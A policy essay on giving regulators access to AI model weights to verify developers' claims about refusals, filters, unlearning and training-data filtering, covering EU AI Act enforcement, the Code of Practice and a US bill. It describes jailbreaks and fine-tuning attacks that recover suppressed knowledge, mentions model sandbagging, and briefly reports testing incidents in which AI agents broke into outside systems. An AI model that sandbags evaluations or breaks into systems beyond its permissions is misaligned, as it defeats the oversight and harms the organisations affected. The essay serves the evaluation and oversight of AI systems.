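# Mandated access to model weights for checking AI developers' robustness and unlearning claims

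## What developers claim, and what access each check needs

A large language model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy can run the model, observe its internal workings and alter it. Some developers publish their weights, and their models are called "open-weight". The companies behind the best-known commercial systems mostly keep theirs private. Customers of these "closed" models send text to the company's servers and read what comes back.

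Developers make safety claims in launch posts and in the long technical documents known as system cards. An outsider can check some of these claims just by using the product. Other claims are about what the model contains, and an outsider can check those only if the developer provides the means. Mandated weight access would require developers to provide those means to a trusted party, but not to release the weights to the public. Whether such a rule is worthwhile depends on how many safety claims can't be checked without weight access, and on how much access those checks need.

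### Four ways to hold knowledge back

A model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict text from an enormous collection. If the collection covers virology or malware, the model will learn about those subjects. Fine-tuning is further training, after pretraining, on a small set of examples. It costs much less than pretraining and can change the model's behavior drastically. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into a polite assistant, and anyone else who can fine-tune the model can use it to reverse the developer's changes.

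A developer who worries about dangerous knowledge can step in at several points, and each kind of intervention supports a different claim.

A developer can fine-tune the model to refuse. xAI, the maker of Grok, tested this on several thousand requests that break its rules. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model answered a share of 0.00 of them, and at most 0.02 when the user added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. The violation rate rose to 0.30 when the model had tools and was given explicitly malicious tasks. These results measure the model's behaviour. The same card also gives its score, before safeguards, on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone build weapons or mount cyberattacks. Grok 4.20 scored 0.91 on the biology questions, against a human baseline of 0.61, so the model still has this knowledge, and xAI does not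 claim otherwise.

Developers can also put a filter around the model, which is a separate program, often a smaller model called a classifier, that checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it identifies as dangerous. xAI has one for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is a clearer example because nothing has been removed from the underlying model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 hands certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and that it has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.

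Unlearning is a more ambitious kind of training, meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a model that already has them. If it works, a jailbreak can't bring them back. But a model that has lost a fact can get the same quiz score as one that has only stopped showing it. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes this as a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

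Finally, the developer can try to keep the model from learning the material by removing it from the training data. This filtering happens before training, unlike the filter around the model, which works while people use it. Anthropic tested the approach experimentally in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a classifier to score each document for harmful content on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. They removed the documents above a threshold, trained a model from scratch on the rest, and compared it with an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data. Accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gets 25%, so the margin over chance shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, the one-third reduction the paper reports. Scores on ordinary knowledge, code and prose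 did not drop significantly.

A third is a modest effect, and 5.8 points remain. Filtering the training data does not guarantee that the model never learned the filtered material. Documents slip past the classifier, and a model may use harmless chemistry and biology to work out some of what was removed.

Developers can claim robustness for any of these interventions, meaning that a safeguard holds against a stated kind of attack. The tests needed depend on the attack. A claim that refusals hold against jailbreaks needs quite different tests from the similar-sounding claim that they hold against fine-tuning.

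### What closed developers have said

Unlearning claims are common in research papers but appear to be rare for closed frontier models. There are many system cards, and they run to nearly 200 pages, so the evidence can't establish that closed developers never make such claims. These developers do report at length on refusals and filters.

The nearest thing to a removal claim comes from Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. The model's cyber capabilities were weaker than those of Anthropic's strongest model at the time, and Anthropic added that "during its training we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". The statement includes no method or result. The efforts could have involved unlearning, filtering the training data, or leaving out some training exercises, so a verifier (whoever checks a claim from outside the developer) would hardly know what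 to test.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses different wording. It describes Opus 5 as a general-purpose model "not specifically trained for cyber tasks". SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic presents the model's weakness at writing working exploits as deliberate. But not teaching a skill is a much weaker step than removing it. Opus 5 still beat Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, which Anthropic attributes to general gains in ability.

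Anthropic has also published research on GRAM, a method that gives a model a separate compartment for each category of dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses), so that the developer can later remove a compartment. Anthropic states that it has not applied GRAM to any production model and is not sure that it ever will. Chen and colleagues, who reported Anthropic's data-filtering experiment, do not say that any released Claude model went through the procedure, and they left for future work the question of whether fine-tuning restores the knowledge.

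OpenAI has gone further with data filtering. For GPT-5, a closed model, it described classifiers that help keep harmful or sensitive content, such as sexual material involving minors, out of the training data. It was more specific about gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it released in 2025. OpenAI filtered their pretraining data for hazardous biosecurity knowledge "by reusing the CBRN pre-training filters from GPT-4o". GPT-4o is closed, so this is also a data-filtering claim about a closed model, made in passing in another model's documentation.

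gpt-oss also came with a claim about fine-tuning. OpenAI trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and cyber. OpenAI concluded that it stayed below "High", a danger threshold in the company's own safety framework, "even with robust fine-tuning that leveraged OpenAI's field-leading training stack". This is the sort of claim that nobody can check without altering the model. It is also a claim about a model that anyone can download, so anyone with the hardware can check it.

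The research literature has the same pattern. The main examples on the data side are *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which reports that models trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which is about filtering pieces of text much smaller than a document. Critics likewise mostly test academic unlearning methods on open models, because those are the models they can access.

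This slightly weakens the case for a mandate. A law that covered only unlearning claims about closed models would apply to very little for now. It would matter more if such claims became common, or if the law let a verifier check whether a model still has the knowledge it refuses to provide, even when the developer has made no claim about this.

### Access to the model, to information, and time

"Access" covers many arrangements, and until recently there was no common vocabulary for them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) supply one in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They start from the Code of Practice, the EU's voluntary 2025 code that providers of general-purpose models can use to show they comply with the AI Act. The Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but leaves the word vague. Charnock and colleagues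 split access into three parts.

Testers can have three levels of access to the model itself. With black-box access, the tester sends inputs and reads outputs. With grey-box access, the tester can also see log-probabilities (the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, on a log scale), observe some of the activations (the intermediate values computed on the way to an answer), and fine-tune the model on data they choose. White-box access gives the tester all the activations and the gradients, which show how the output would shift if a given weight changed. It also lets the tester change the model's internal states and fine-tune with a custom loss function, which sets what the training optimizes for.

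Charnock and colleagues count access to a "helpful-only" model, a version without training against harmful answers, as black-box access. They count access with the filters switched off the same way. Both fit their definition because the tester still only enters prompts and reads answers. Ordinary customers get neither, so both are deep access in the sense of going beyond the public interface, even though neither gives the tester access to the weights.

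Access to information is a separate category that covers the training data, how the developer deploys the model, the developer's own test results and the safeguards, each in minimal, substantial or comprehensive detail. For training data, minimal detail means a list of excluded topics, while comprehensive detail means the filtering criteria and the chance to run controlled searches on the dataset.

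Access also has to last long enough for the check. The Code treats 20 business days as the norm for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. That is enough time to try known jailbreaks and run public benchmarks, but not to design, test and fix a fine-tuning attack.

Charnock and colleagues group these into three Access Levels. AL1 is black-box access with limited information, including the filters' architecture and performance figures. AL2 adds log-probabilities and fine-tuning on the tester's own data. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information and more than 20 business days. They believe the levels match three standards named in the Code ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes), though the text can be read in other ways. They also think AL2 is "clearly within reach for frontier AI companies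 today".

One kind of access cannot replace another. For example, a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off) is very hard to find by black-box testing, even for an evaluator who has read the whole training set.

### Matching the claim to the access

Charnock and colleagues had tests for dangerous capabilities in mind and did not match access levels to safety claims. The matches below are inferred from what each form of access lets a tester do.

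| Claim | Least access that can test it | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | Black-box, ideally with the filters off so that they do not mask the model's own answers | Sends harmful requests and jailbreaks, and counts the answers |
| A filter blocks | Black-box, ideally with a helpful-only model behind the filter, so that anything the filter misses shows up | Tries to get disguised requests and answers past the filter |
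| The knowledge was removed | Grey-box: log-probabilities and fine-tuning on the tester's own data. White-box to change the internals directly | Runs a recovery test: does the knowledge return after a little fine-tuning or a change inside the model? |
| The knowledge was never learned | The same grey-box access, plus detailed information on the training data and how the developer filtered them | Runs a recovery test, and searches the data for what slipped through |

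Outside testers can check refusals and filters by looking at the model's outputs. If the developer says that the model will not explain how to culture a pathogen, one transcript in which it does so disproves the claim. But there are far too many possible inputs to try, and Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks. A clean result therefore shows only that this team found nothing with the effort it spent. Someone attacking a closed model through its public interface has the same limits, though, so the test at least measures robustness to that kind of attack.

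An unlearning claim says that a model no longer has certain knowledge, but a low test score is equally consistent with the knowledge being deleted or only suppressed. Black-box testing can sometimes refute the claim but cannot confirm it. Microsoft Research, for example, got different results from the standard tests by changing the questions and using strategic prompts. Log-probabilities already help, because they show whether the model still ranks the right answer first when it does not give it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of the Anthropic Fellows programme found that 14 of 23 publicly available "unlearned" models still did so on most of the questions that the original model had got right.

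If a tester fine-tunes a model on virology in a recovery test and it then answers virology questions, the model may have learned the material from the fine-tuning rather than recovered it. To check, the tester can fine-tune on some facts and test on others, or compare how fast the model learns with how fast a model that never had the knowledge learns. The second method is mostly impractical for closed frontier models, because an outsider cannot train a comparable model from scratch and the developer has little reason to pay for one.

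Even for a closed model, it matters whether unlearning removed the knowledge or only hid it if customers can fine-tune the model through a hosted service, as Microsoft's Azure has allowed with GPT-4o, or if somebody steals the weights. It also matters if the developer loosens other safeguards because it believes the knowledge is gone. Otherwise, the difference doesn't matter as long as the public interface is the only way to reach the model and nobody can get the knowledge out through it.

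### What "access to the weights" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three arrangements.

The developer can give the verifier a copy of the weights. The verifier then runs the model on its own machines and can try anything, without the developer watching or deciding which tools to provide. This arrangement gives the verifier the most independence, but it also creates a second place from which someone could steal the weights.

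The verifier can also work on the weights where they are, either in the developer's building or through an interface to the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues point out that such an interface can allow white-box methods without the weights leaving the servers. The verifier chooses the tests, but the developer still controls the environment where they run and has to build the tools they require.

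In the third arrangement, the verifier designs the tests, and the developer runs them and reports the results. The work on gpt-oss came close to this. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to try to make it dangerous, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method. OpenAI considered a recommendation in scope only if it bore on catastrophic risk and on better ways to draw out or measure dangerous abilities, and if OpenAI could carry it out within 14 business days with data it could obtain (METR, 2025). METR did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. Because the experiments began as OpenAI's own, METR's role was closer to peer review than to designing tests for OpenAI to run.

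No check in the table strictly requires a copy of the weights. A recovery test needs someone to fine-tune the model and examine its internals, and they can do both on the developer's servers. The main benefit of a copy is that the verifier doesn't have to take the developer's word for which model it is testing or what happened during the run.

These proposals also involve four kinds of verifier. A regulator is a public authority that enforces the law. A safety institute is a government body that does technical testing, such as the UK's AI Security Institute or CAISI in the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic have already let both institutes test several versions of their filters. An accredited evaluator would be a private organisation, like METR or Apollo Research, that a recognised body has certified for the work. A vetted researcher is an academic or other independent expert who has passed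 a screening. According to Charnock and colleagues, no external evaluator had piloted white-box access to a closed model as of January 2026.

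## The case for giving regulators a legal right to the weights

Outsiders who test closed models usually do so with the developer's permission. The developer decides which version they see, which tools they get and how long they have, and it can refuse access. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute no access to Mythos 5.1 before releasing it.

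Supporters of a legal right to the weights think a public authority, rather than the developer, should decide what the authority needs to see to check a claim. They think the developer should have to provide it or pay a penalty.

In 2026, the European Commission, which enforces much of EU law, could not yet demand access to models, so it depended on developers to grant it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but that "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview had produced no access. The UK institute had already tested Mythos directly. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos, its spokesperson avoided the question.

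*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) argues that testers will miss some risks if they can only send prompts and read answers. Uuk wrote it on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. He cites METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025, in which METR warned that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" (deliberate underperformance on a test) and that it had limited access to information it needed to interpret the results. Uuk concludes that METR could not have detected sandbagging without seeing the model's internal reasoning.

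This is a good argument for deeper access but a weaker one for access to weights, because a developer can share the reasoning a model writes before it answers without sharing the weights. The case for access to weights is stronger for unlearning claims, because outsiders can run a recovery test on a closed model only if the developer agrees or the law requires the developer to allow it.

Uuk also has a legal reason for wanting the weights named. The EU's AI Act mentions access through APIs, which let other programs use a model, and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A developer could spend years in court arguing that this wording does not include weights.

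### From a written question to a fine

The AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office supervises these companies, and its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

The AI Office normally starts by requesting documents and information under Article 91 of the EU AI Act. If that does not settle the matter, *Article 92* allows it to evaluate the model itself, after consulting the AI Board, where the member states are represented. It may do so only to check whether the company complies with the Act, if the answers under Article 91 were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks (large-scale risks specific to the most capable models), particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

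The Commission cannot demand weights just because a developer has made a bold claim. The Act has no specific rule about unlearning claims, so the Commission would have to connect the claim to something the Act does regulate, such as the duty of companies with powerful models to assess and reduce the risks.

Before it requests access, the AI Office can choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal testing and safeguards. This gives the company a chance to produce better evidence voluntarily, and it helps the Office find out which versions and tools exist before it has to write its request.

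The Commission then adopts a decision requesting access. The decision must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for the request, set a deadline, and specify the fines for failing to provide access.

The Commission can also appoint independent experts to run the evaluation on its behalf. It can select them through an open call, a standing list or public procurement, or take them directly from the scientific panel. The developer can object to an expert but cannot veto the appointment. A private evaluator could in principle do the same work it does today, but on terms set by the Commission rather than the developer.

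Article 101 lets the Commission fine companies that ignore an information request or obstruct an evaluation. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts the maximum at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It must act within five years of the conduct. Each request for access restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, and the period pauses while a court case is pending.

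A fine does not force a company to hand over the weights, though. The company might decide that 3% of one year's turnover is an acceptable price for keeping its most valuable asset on its own servers. Uuk therefore asked for clear rules on periodic penalty payments, which build up until the company complies. The final rules mention these payments when they set time limits, but don't explain when or how the Commission can impose them.

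The Commission's bigger threat is Article 93, which lets it request corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict a model's availability in the EU. In an emergency, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. This requires a risk of serious damage and a finding that, at first sight, the company has broken the Act. A company's refusal to give access could contribute to such a finding but would not by itself show that the model was dangerous.

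### What the Commission can ask for

The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. An implementing regulation sets out how to apply an existing law. Article 2 of this one gives a list of what access to a model "may include":

- APIs and "internal access"
- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
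- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction.

The last item appears to cover reading and changing activations, which is most of what white-box testers want. Access may also include "all levels of access granted to employees", and the Commission can go beyond that. Tying access to what employees have is useful because regulators don't need to know in advance what tools a company has built. For example, if a researcher at the company can run the model with its filters off, the Commission can ask to do the same.

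A company could still argue in court that access to weights goes beyond what the Act allows, since an implementing regulation cannot extend the law. That argument looks weak, because the Act's wording is broad and it would be odd if it covered the source code but not the weights that the code runs.

A developer would have a better argument if it relied on the requirement that access be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The Commission would struggle to justify demanding weights to check refusals or filters, and a developer can offer most of what a recovery test needs through an interface. The Commission would need a reason to demand more than that, such as wanting to alter the model's internals directly or doubting that the interface led to the right model.

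If the developer does offer an interface, Article 2 forbids technical or other constraints on it that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". A fine-tuning service that rejected virology data would probably break this rule if the test were about virology. The decision can also set minimum speeds and capacities, so that a company cannot formally comply while allowing only a few experiments a week.

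The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that could record what the testers do, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. Logs would show the developer the test questions, and it could then train its next version to fail those questions about viruses without removing the rest of the knowledge. The regulation has no procedure for confirming that the developer has stopped recording, so testers working on the developer's servers would have to find another way to check.

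Most of this was already in the Commission's March 2026 draft. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) lists APIs, source code, weights and hosting infrastructure among what the Commission could demand under the draft. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* adds employee-level access and the power over logging.

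The Commission made modest changes after the consultation and left the right to ask for weights intact. The draft would have let it order a company to "disable and remove" logging, but the final version mentions only disabling it. The draft called for access "in a timely and effective manner", and the final version requires it "without undue delay" and within the deadline set in the decision. Companies got 21 days instead of 14 to answer preliminary findings. The Commission also added a duty for experts to declare their interests, which the Future of Life Institute had requested.

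### Does it include versions without safeguards?

The Future of Life Institute wanted the regulation to cover versions of a model from before the developer applied safety measures, as well as the released version. Uuk reasons that testing the earlier version shows what the model can do, while testing the released one shows how much risk remains with the safeguards working. Evaluators who see only the released version may miss important abilities that its refusals hide.

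The final regulation does not mention these versions, so the institute did not get the explicit guarantee it asked for. The Commission may still be able to obtain them, because Article 2 allows it to ask for employee-level access, and employees at AI companies often work with versions that lack safeguards. The developer must also provide "all the elements" of the model that the evaluation needs. If the Commission has the weights and can fine-tune them, its own experts can try to remove the refusals.

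Article 92 leaves unclear which versions of a model it covers. It refers to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and the Act's definition of such a model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could argue that an intermediate version it never sold is a separate research model. The Commission could reply that this version is an earlier state of the same product, and that nobody can evaluate the product's safeguards without it. The Commission's reading seems more natural, but an explicit sentence in the Act would have avoided the argument.

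### Testing one unlearning claim

Suppose a developer announces that its model has unlearned what it knew about a group of dangerous viruses. The AI Office asks for evidence under Article 91. The developer sends results from a test of 400 four-option questions, on which the model's score fell from 80% to 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. (These figures and the ones below are invented.) Because the score could have fallen whether the knowledge was removed or only suppressed, the AI Office judges the evidence insufficient, consults the AI Board and decides to test the model.

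The access decision might then look like this:

| What the decision covers | What it would specify for this test |
|---|---|
| Legal basis, purpose and reasons | Article 92(1)(a). The Commission needs to know whether the knowledge returns after fine-tuning, and the quiz scores cannot settle that |
| Components | The weights of the released model and of the last version saved before unlearning, with the code to run and train both |
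| Technical means and tools | Log-probabilities, fine-tuning on the experts' own data, and the ability to read and change activations |
| Conditions | Filters off, and no logging of the experts' questions, training data or results |
| Minimum performance | Enough computing power for, say, 30 fine-tuning runs in the period planned for the test |
| Deadline and penalty | The date by which access must begin, and the fines under Article 101 |

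The experts would split the questions into two sets of 200 that depend on different facts. They would fine-tune the released model on the facts behind one set and test it on the other. If its score on the untrained set rose to 75%, the model had probably kept the knowledge, because the fine-tuning did not include those facts. If the score stayed near 26%, this attack would have failed to recover the knowledge, though a longer or more skilful one might still succeed.

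To help interpret the result, the experts can give the version from before unlearning the same fine-tuning and see whether the training itself damages the model's performance. That version also sets an upper limit on how much knowledge there was to recover. It is not a substitute for a model that never learned the material, and nothing in Article 2 clearly obliges the developer to train one.

A score of 45% would be harder to judge, because neither the AI Act nor the implementing regulation defines how much knowledge may return before an unlearning claim counts as false. Martino Lena accepts that access is necessary but objects that, under the EU system, companies still choose many of the standards by which regulators judge them. For example, when OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes because it would rather overestimate the model's abilities than miss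 some. Lena finds that choice defensible, but she wants a public list of the points at which companies make such choices, so that regulators can compare and challenge them. Deciding what counts as "removed" would be one of those points.

If the developer in the example claimed to have filtered the viruses out of the training data, the experts would want to search that data, which Article 2 does not mention. The Commission could try to reach it through employee-level access or ask for information about it under Article 91. The decision would also need to set how long the experts may work. Uuk asked for evaluation periods that match the model's complexity and risk, but the final regulation leaves their length to the Commission.

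### What the Commission had done by December 2026

So far the Commission has mostly asked questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, asking some developers of the most advanced models how they protect those models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the companies. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

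The pressure increased after incidents during testing that summer, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's models gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. According to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, both companies told the Commission about the incidents before they told the public.

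Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported that in September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gained the ability to use Mythos 5, three months after Anthropic had released it to selected partners. There is no indication that ENISA inspected the weights, and Article 92 gives its powers to the Commission rather than to ENISA. The access came less than six weeks after the Commission's powers took effect, so the threat of compulsion may have helped, but the timing alone does not establish that.

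In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Insufficient information is one of the grounds for an Article 92 evaluation, but the Act refers to information gathered under Article 91, not to voluntary disclosures.

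The Commission questioned both companies again on 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that it asked how many incidents there had been and which took place in Europe. The AI Office was still analysing the replies to its earlier requests. Virkkunen said that such requests always come first and investigations could follow.

By early December the European Commission had not announced an Article 92 evaluation of any model. It may have started one quietly, since the implementing regulation does not require it to announce evaluations or publish their results. But its public activity suggests it is still preparing. Its *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on how to carry out "embedded evaluations", in which outside assessors work inside a company.

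The AI Office may also lack the staff to use its powers often. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies from around the world. A recovery test on a frontier model needs specialists who can fine-tune very large models and recognise when an attack has failed for technical reasons. Uuk concedes that qualified evaluators are scarce, and he would let people move straight from AI companies into the role until August 2028. Keeping such experts independent is a separate problem, as is a regulator's ability to keep the weights safe.

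### Models that are not yet on the market

Developers make many safety decisions before release, and the EU's power may not cover that period. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

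If that is right, the Commission can check an unlearning claim once the model is on sale but generally cannot insist on checking it beforehand. According to Stan's article, the EU's powers include evaluation before release, but that is hard to reconcile with the official's answer or with the Act's definition of a general-purpose model. For a closed model, a late check is still useful because the Commission can restrict the model if the claim proves false. But if the developer relied on the claim when deciding to publish the weights, the check comes too late, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

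In October, Hungary published a discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026) reports that the team would join companies' work during development and testing, assess risks and, if necessary, slow or stop a model's development. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, argued on 1 December that companies' voluntary commitments are not enough and that governments need to take over such initiatives. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that Hungary wants evaluators to be vetted in advance and have security clearance, and that Finland and Estonia have called for an independent capacity to evaluate the most advanced models.

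A team inside the company could see a model before and after unlearning and watch how the developer tests it, so it would not have to guess which versions to ask for. But Hungary's paper is only a basis for discussion. If the Act does exclude models in development, the EU would probably have to change the law to give the team compulsory powers.

### The American bill and the position in the UK

A US Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), would go further than the EU rules in several respects. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers of advanced AI systems to take part. On request, developers would have to give the Secretary of Energy whatever the programme needed, which "may include" the code, training data, weights and detailed information about how they trained the system.

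The bill would only require that a request be for materials necessary to carry out the programme. It has no equivalent of the EU's two grounds for an evaluation. Developers also could not deploy a system, including by releasing it as open source, unless they complied. This would give the government access before deployment, when the EU's power is weakest.

The EU sets a maximum fine, whereas the bill sets a minimum of $1 million for each day of a violation. A developer that refused to comply for a year would owe at least $365 million and would still have no right to deploy its system.

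The programme would use expert red teams to attack systems and find their weaknesses, with jailbreaking techniques at least as strong as those expected in the real world. Where feasible, it would also arrange independent assessments and blind evaluations. Its main purpose is to give Congress evidence for future regulation, and checking companies' claims about their models would be a by-product. Participating companies would receive a formal report on the results, but much of the testing would be classified, so the public might never learn whether a particular claim was true.

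Senator Josh Hawley introduced the bill on 29 September 2025, and it was still in the Senate's commerce committee in December 2025. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

The UK's AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced public testing bodies, but it works by agreement with developers and appears to have no power to compel them. Anthropic was therefore able to withhold Mythos 5.1 from the institute before release without breaking any rule. It is unclear whether any country outside the EU has a law in force that specifically entitles a regulator to demand a model's weights.

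## The case for independent evaluators working to set rules

A legal right to the weights is little use to a regulator that has nobody who can test them. One answer is to give the job to specialist evaluators, private companies or non-profits that are approved by an official body and follow published standards. Developers would have to give them access to the weights. Supporters think that governments have too few experts and that developers should not evaluate their own models.

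Government is short of technical staff. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* carries a statement from the experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice. In July 2025 they urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and its whole AI Act team to 200. They warned that talent would instead go to the UK's AI Security Institute, which uses headhunters and pays technical staff far more than governments usually do. A year later the AI Office was adding 38 people.

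Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* for a profession of AI auditors. Companies already show confidential material, under strict terms, to financial auditors, prospective buyers and the security firms they hire to break into their systems, and AI developers could do the same with AI auditors. The auditors would publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on without seeing that material. A separate body would accredit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board supervises accounting firms in the United States.

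Several contributors work for organisations that could be paid to do these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. That is a reason to be careful with their estimates of cost and readiness, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. A bigger problem is that private evaluators recruit from the same small pool of experts as governments. They can pay more and act faster, which helps, but accrediting an organisation doesn't increase the number of people who know how to attack a frontier model.

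### What the Code of Practice promises evaluators

The EU already has a partial version of this arrangement. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) includes a Safety and Security chapter that sets out commitments for developers that sign it. The chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and the drafters assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies.

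Appendix 3 requires a developer to test a model before putting it on the market and to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" also test it for each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The evaluators need expertise in that risk and in testing models, good information security, and an agreement to keep commercial secrets. They may not depend on the developer financially or take direction from it about their conclusions. The developer chooses them but must explain its choice to the AI Office.

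The clause on access matters most for unlearning claims. Evaluators must have "adequate access" to the model, including, "as appropriate", its activations, gradients and logits (the raw scores behind the probabilities of possible next words). The clause also covers the version with the fewest safety measures, such as a helpful-only model if one exists.

The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum that a term requires, but "as appropriate" greatly weakens that guarantee. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so an evaluator gets gradients only if the test needs them, and the developer is the first to decide whether it does.

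Neither the weights nor fine-tuning appears in the access clause. An evaluator with activations and gradients would have most of what white-box access offers, but a developer could refuse to hand over a copy of the weights without breaking any explicit promise. Fine-tuning appears twice elsewhere in Appendix 3, as a way to draw out everything a model can do and as an attack that tests of safeguards should include. Outside evaluators work under the same appendix, so they have a good argument that adequate access includes fine-tuning. The developer could reply that its own staff had done the fine-tuning.

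The Code's provisions on practical support are more generous. Evaluators should get enough time, computing power and engineering help, along with relevant training data and earlier test results. The developer may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs or the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission. Like the Commission's power over logging, this restriction protects the test questions.

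After release, the developer must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the strongest version on the market, its chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before answering), and the matching version with the fewest safety measures. The commitment to provide that last version is clearer than its pre-release counterpart, which is qualified by "as appropriate". However, the post-release clause omits activations, gradients and fine-tuning. The developer can provide access through an API, on its premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the weights for everyone, and none of these options clearly gives the evaluator a private copy.

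The developer also may not retaliate against evaluators for testing or publishing if they follow certain conditions, such as not endangering the public and not misusing customers' data. It can delay publication for at most 30 business days after learning of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary. At this stage the developer may look at the results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and it needs the evaluators' permission to train on them.

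### The two exemptions

A developer can skip outside evaluation before release in two situations. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with respect to the risk in question. The reference can be a model that went through the Code's full risk assessment, or simply one that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The developer must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Samwald and colleagues then set three conditions for the new model:

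- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that kind of harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", apart from margins of error and small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- No known difference between the models, including in their safeguards, could be expected to raise the risk materially.

The same exemption removes the duty to give evaluators access after release. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the assessments it skipped.

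The second exemption applies when the developer looks for a qualified evaluator and fails to appoint one. The developer must have started the search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Because few organisations can attack a frontier model's biology safeguards by fine-tuning, a developer could search in good faith and still fail to appoint an evaluator.

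The first draft of the Code, published in November 2024, was stronger on this point. It called for sufficient independent expert testing before release and contained neither exemption, though it was more general and left much of the detail to later drafts. Under the final text, a developer can bring a model to market on the basis of its own benchmark results.

### How an unlearning claim could go untested

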